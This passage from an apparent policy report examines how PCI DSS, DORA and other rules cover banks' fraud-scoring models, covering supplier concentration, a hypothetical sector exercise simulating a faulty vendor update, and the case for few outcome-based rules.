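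Version 4.0.1 of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), published in 2024, requires firms to keep audit logs for 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. Firms must also use software that detects unauthorised changes to critical files. If a firm counts its fraud models and thresholds among those files, the software could detect that someone had replaced them. But the standard requires these comparisons only once a week, so an altered model could run for days before anyone noticed.

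The standard is meant to protect card data, so it does not require a fraud model to be accurate or a fallback to be ready. The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Status | Signing | Logging | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA and its standards | EU law | Not specified for models | Required, with protection against tampering | Backup capacity and yearly tests |
| Current EU payment rules | EU law | Not specified for models | Required for transactions | Authentication when the risk analysis is unavailable |
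| American model guidance | Guidance | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| British resilience rules | Binding rules | Not specified | Not specified | Limits on disruption, but no set method |
| PCI DSS | Contract | Detection of changed files | Required for 12 months | Not required |

### Suppliers that many banks share

A bank can comply with every rule in the table and still depend on the same supplier as its competitors. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses that financial firms reported. The three most common suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. These figures cover all uses of AI, so they are only indirect evidence about fraud scoring. FICO's claim that 9,000 institutions used its fraud software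 is more direct evidence, but it does not include how many had another model ready.

DORA addresses this dependence in two ways. A bank remains responsible for services it buys, and must keep a register of its technology contracts, assess how easily it could replace an important supplier, and prepare an exit plan. European authorities also directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, mainly providers of cloud, data-centre and other technology services. A fraud-scoring specialist could be essential to many banks' payments but too small to be designated.

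The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, proposed ways to monitor financial firms' dependence on outside suppliers in October 2025. Its suggested indicators include how critical a supplier's service is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily firms could switch. The proposals do not bind banks. For fraud scoring, a regulator could ask each bank which supplier scores its payments, what share of payments that supplier scores, and how long the bank could manage without the service. The regulator would also have to ask about the suppliers' own suppliers, because two banks that use different fraud-scoring companies might still depend on the same cloud company.

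A fault at one bank can delay payments at others even if they share no supplier. On 16 November 2026, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase slowed transactions for hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Chase Bank Outage*. Boston 25 News' *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* reports that Chase told the Associated Press other banks may have seen delays only on payments involving Chase. Chase has not linked the bug to fraud scoring.

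### Rehearsing a flood of false alerts

DORA allows European authorities to organise exercises across the financial sector for cyberattacks. One such exercise could simulate a poisoned update at a vendor, after which a shared fraud-scoring model still returns scores on time but sends too many legitimate payments to investigators. Most outage drills instead start with a system that stops working.

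Suppose ten banks like the example bank received the update, and each one's alerts doubled to 6,000 a day, and all the extra alerts were false. If the scores no longer helped rank cases, each bank's investigators could review 3,600 alerts and would find about 420 of the 700 flagged frauds. Across the ten banks, about 2,800 flagged frauds a day would go unreviewed. The banks could not lend one another investigators, because all of them would be overloaded at once.

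The exercise could replay a past day's payments with altered scores, so that no customer lost access to their money. Organisers would measure how long each bank took to notice, and check whether it could change its own threshold and whether its fallback model used the same faulty data. They would also test whether the vendor could reverse the update for every client without causing a second surge.

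Such an exercise would take investigators away from real alerts for a day, and a detailed public report could help fraudsters. Testing a few investigators from each bank and then calculating the full workload would take up much less of investigators' time, but it would be less convincing evidence that hundreds of people could coordinate during a real failure.

### Whether more specific rules would help

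Under general duties, a gap can go unnoticed for years. A bank might pass its yearly recovery test by moving the scoring service to another data centre, without testing what happens when the model returns the same score for every payment. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) mainly criticises American regulators for leaving banks to work out many of the risks of AI themselves. That criticism is strongest for language models that investigate alerts, because the guidance excludes those models.

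More specific rules could also do harm. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new American guidance as more flexible and based on principles. The agencies favor flexibility because a practice that suits one bank may not suit another, and that reasoning is sound. If a law required every bank to pass unscored payments below €500, fraudsters would send payments of €499 as soon as they noticed an outage. If it required one type of fallback model, a single flaw could disable every bank's backup. Small banks would also have to pay for controls designed for large ones.

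Liability already gives banks a reason to protect their scoring services. Since October 2024, for example, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of transfer scams for up to £85,000. Liability is a weaker incentive to prevent failures that no customer reports, such as a gap in monitoring that benefits money launderers.

New rules are therefore easiest to justify if they are few and require results without dictating the technology. Regulators could require each bank to count the payments that bypass scoring, measure what share of past fraudulent payments its fallback would have caught, and report both figures confidentially. A daily count would have exposed Metro Bank's gap whatever software it used. These duties would cost far less than a full set of technical rules and would not reveal to fraudsters which payments pass during an outage.
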